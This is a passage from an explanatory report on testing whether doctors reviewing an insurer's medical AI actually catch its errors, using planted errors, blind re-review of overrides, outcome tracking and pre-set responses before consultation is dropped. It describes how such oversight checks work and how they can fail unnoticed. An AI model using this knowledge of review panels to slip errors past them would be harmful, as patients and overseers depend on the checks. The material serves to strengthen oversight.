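With 29 planted errors, seven or more misses show that the panel's catch rate is below 90%, but one to six misses don't show whether it is above or below. Good panels will often miss that many. Five independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time catch 94.2% of errors by majority vote, but they would catch all 29 only 18% of the time. With 300 planted errors and up to 20 misses allowed, they would pass about 78% of the time. The insurer can reach 300 in a year by planting 25 a month. The errors must also differ, because 29 versions of the same mistake test only whether reviewers know about that mistake.

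The correct proposals matter just as much, since a panel that objects to everything would catch every planted error.

Blind re-review by outside doctors shows whether a panel's overrides help. A panel changes the result only when it overrules the AI, so it prevents more mistakes than it causes only if more than half of its overrides are right. In the example above, when the AI errs on 15% of proposals, 60% of the majority's overrides are right, and an outside panel of five would uphold about 59% of the overrides. When the AI errs on 5%, 31% are right and the outside panel would uphold about 33%. A sample of 100 overrides is therefore enough to tell the two situations apart. The outside doctors should come from other institutions, because colleagues may share the original panel's errors.

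The override rate is easy to record but hard to interpret on its own. Doctors override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, according to a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). The paper argues that overrides are valuable information about what clinicians prefer, not mere failures. But those preferences can be wrong, so the insurer needs to check overrides through re-review or against later outcomes before it trains the AI on them.

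A very low blocking rate is easier to interpret. Three doctors with the accuracy assumed here would block about 10% of proposals even if the AI made no mistakes. If they block only 2%, they are either much more accurate than the insurer assumed or no longer judging for themselves, and the insurer can tell which from their answers on the planted cases.

Averages can also hide good reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some consistently outperformed the algorithm. An insurer that finds doctors who do the same could reserve the veto for them, after confirming their results on new files.

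Later outcomes can reveal failures that no reviewer sees. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have known what share of cases it missed.

### Results that should change or end a consultation point

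The insurer should write down beforehand which results will lead to which changes, so that nobody can explain away a bad result.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors is clearly below the target | Reduce their workload or change the question and the material, then test again |
| An outside panel upholds fewer than half of the overrides | Require more objections before a block, or let an objection trigger further review |
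| Overrides almost stop while planted errors get through | Treat recent approvals as unreviewed and check a sample of them |
| Mistaken overrides come mainly from a few reviewers or affect one group of patients | Retest those reviewers and reopen the affected cases |
| Waiting does more harm than the review prevents | Use fewer experts or add reserves; move review after the action if the law allows and the action is reversible |
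| The AI or the mix of cases changes | Recalculate the trigger's threshold and keep a fixed gate in place until new results arrive |
| The AI alone does no worse on either kind of mistake, and no other reason justifies the cost | Remove the consultation point in stages |

Results from elsewhere are not enough for the last step. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, measured accuracy as the chance that an AI ranks a mammogram with cancer above one without. The average was about 89%, but the figure in a new screening programme could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, British researchers who ran Google's system at 12 screening sites had to reset its threshold because the new images differed too much from the earlier ones.

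When mistakes are rare, a small local trial won't establish whether consultation reduces them. Suppose the insurer makes mistakes in 1% of cases with consultation and would accept at most 1.2% without it. If the true rates are equal, the insurer needs about 39,000 cases in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the rate without consultation is within that limit. At 10,000 requests a month, filling both groups takes about eight months.

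During that time, where the law allows, the insurer can drop the consultation for a random half of the cases, starting with the least harmful decisions. If the trial succeeds, experts should still review a random sample, and the insurer should set in advance the error rate at which consultation becomes mandatory again.
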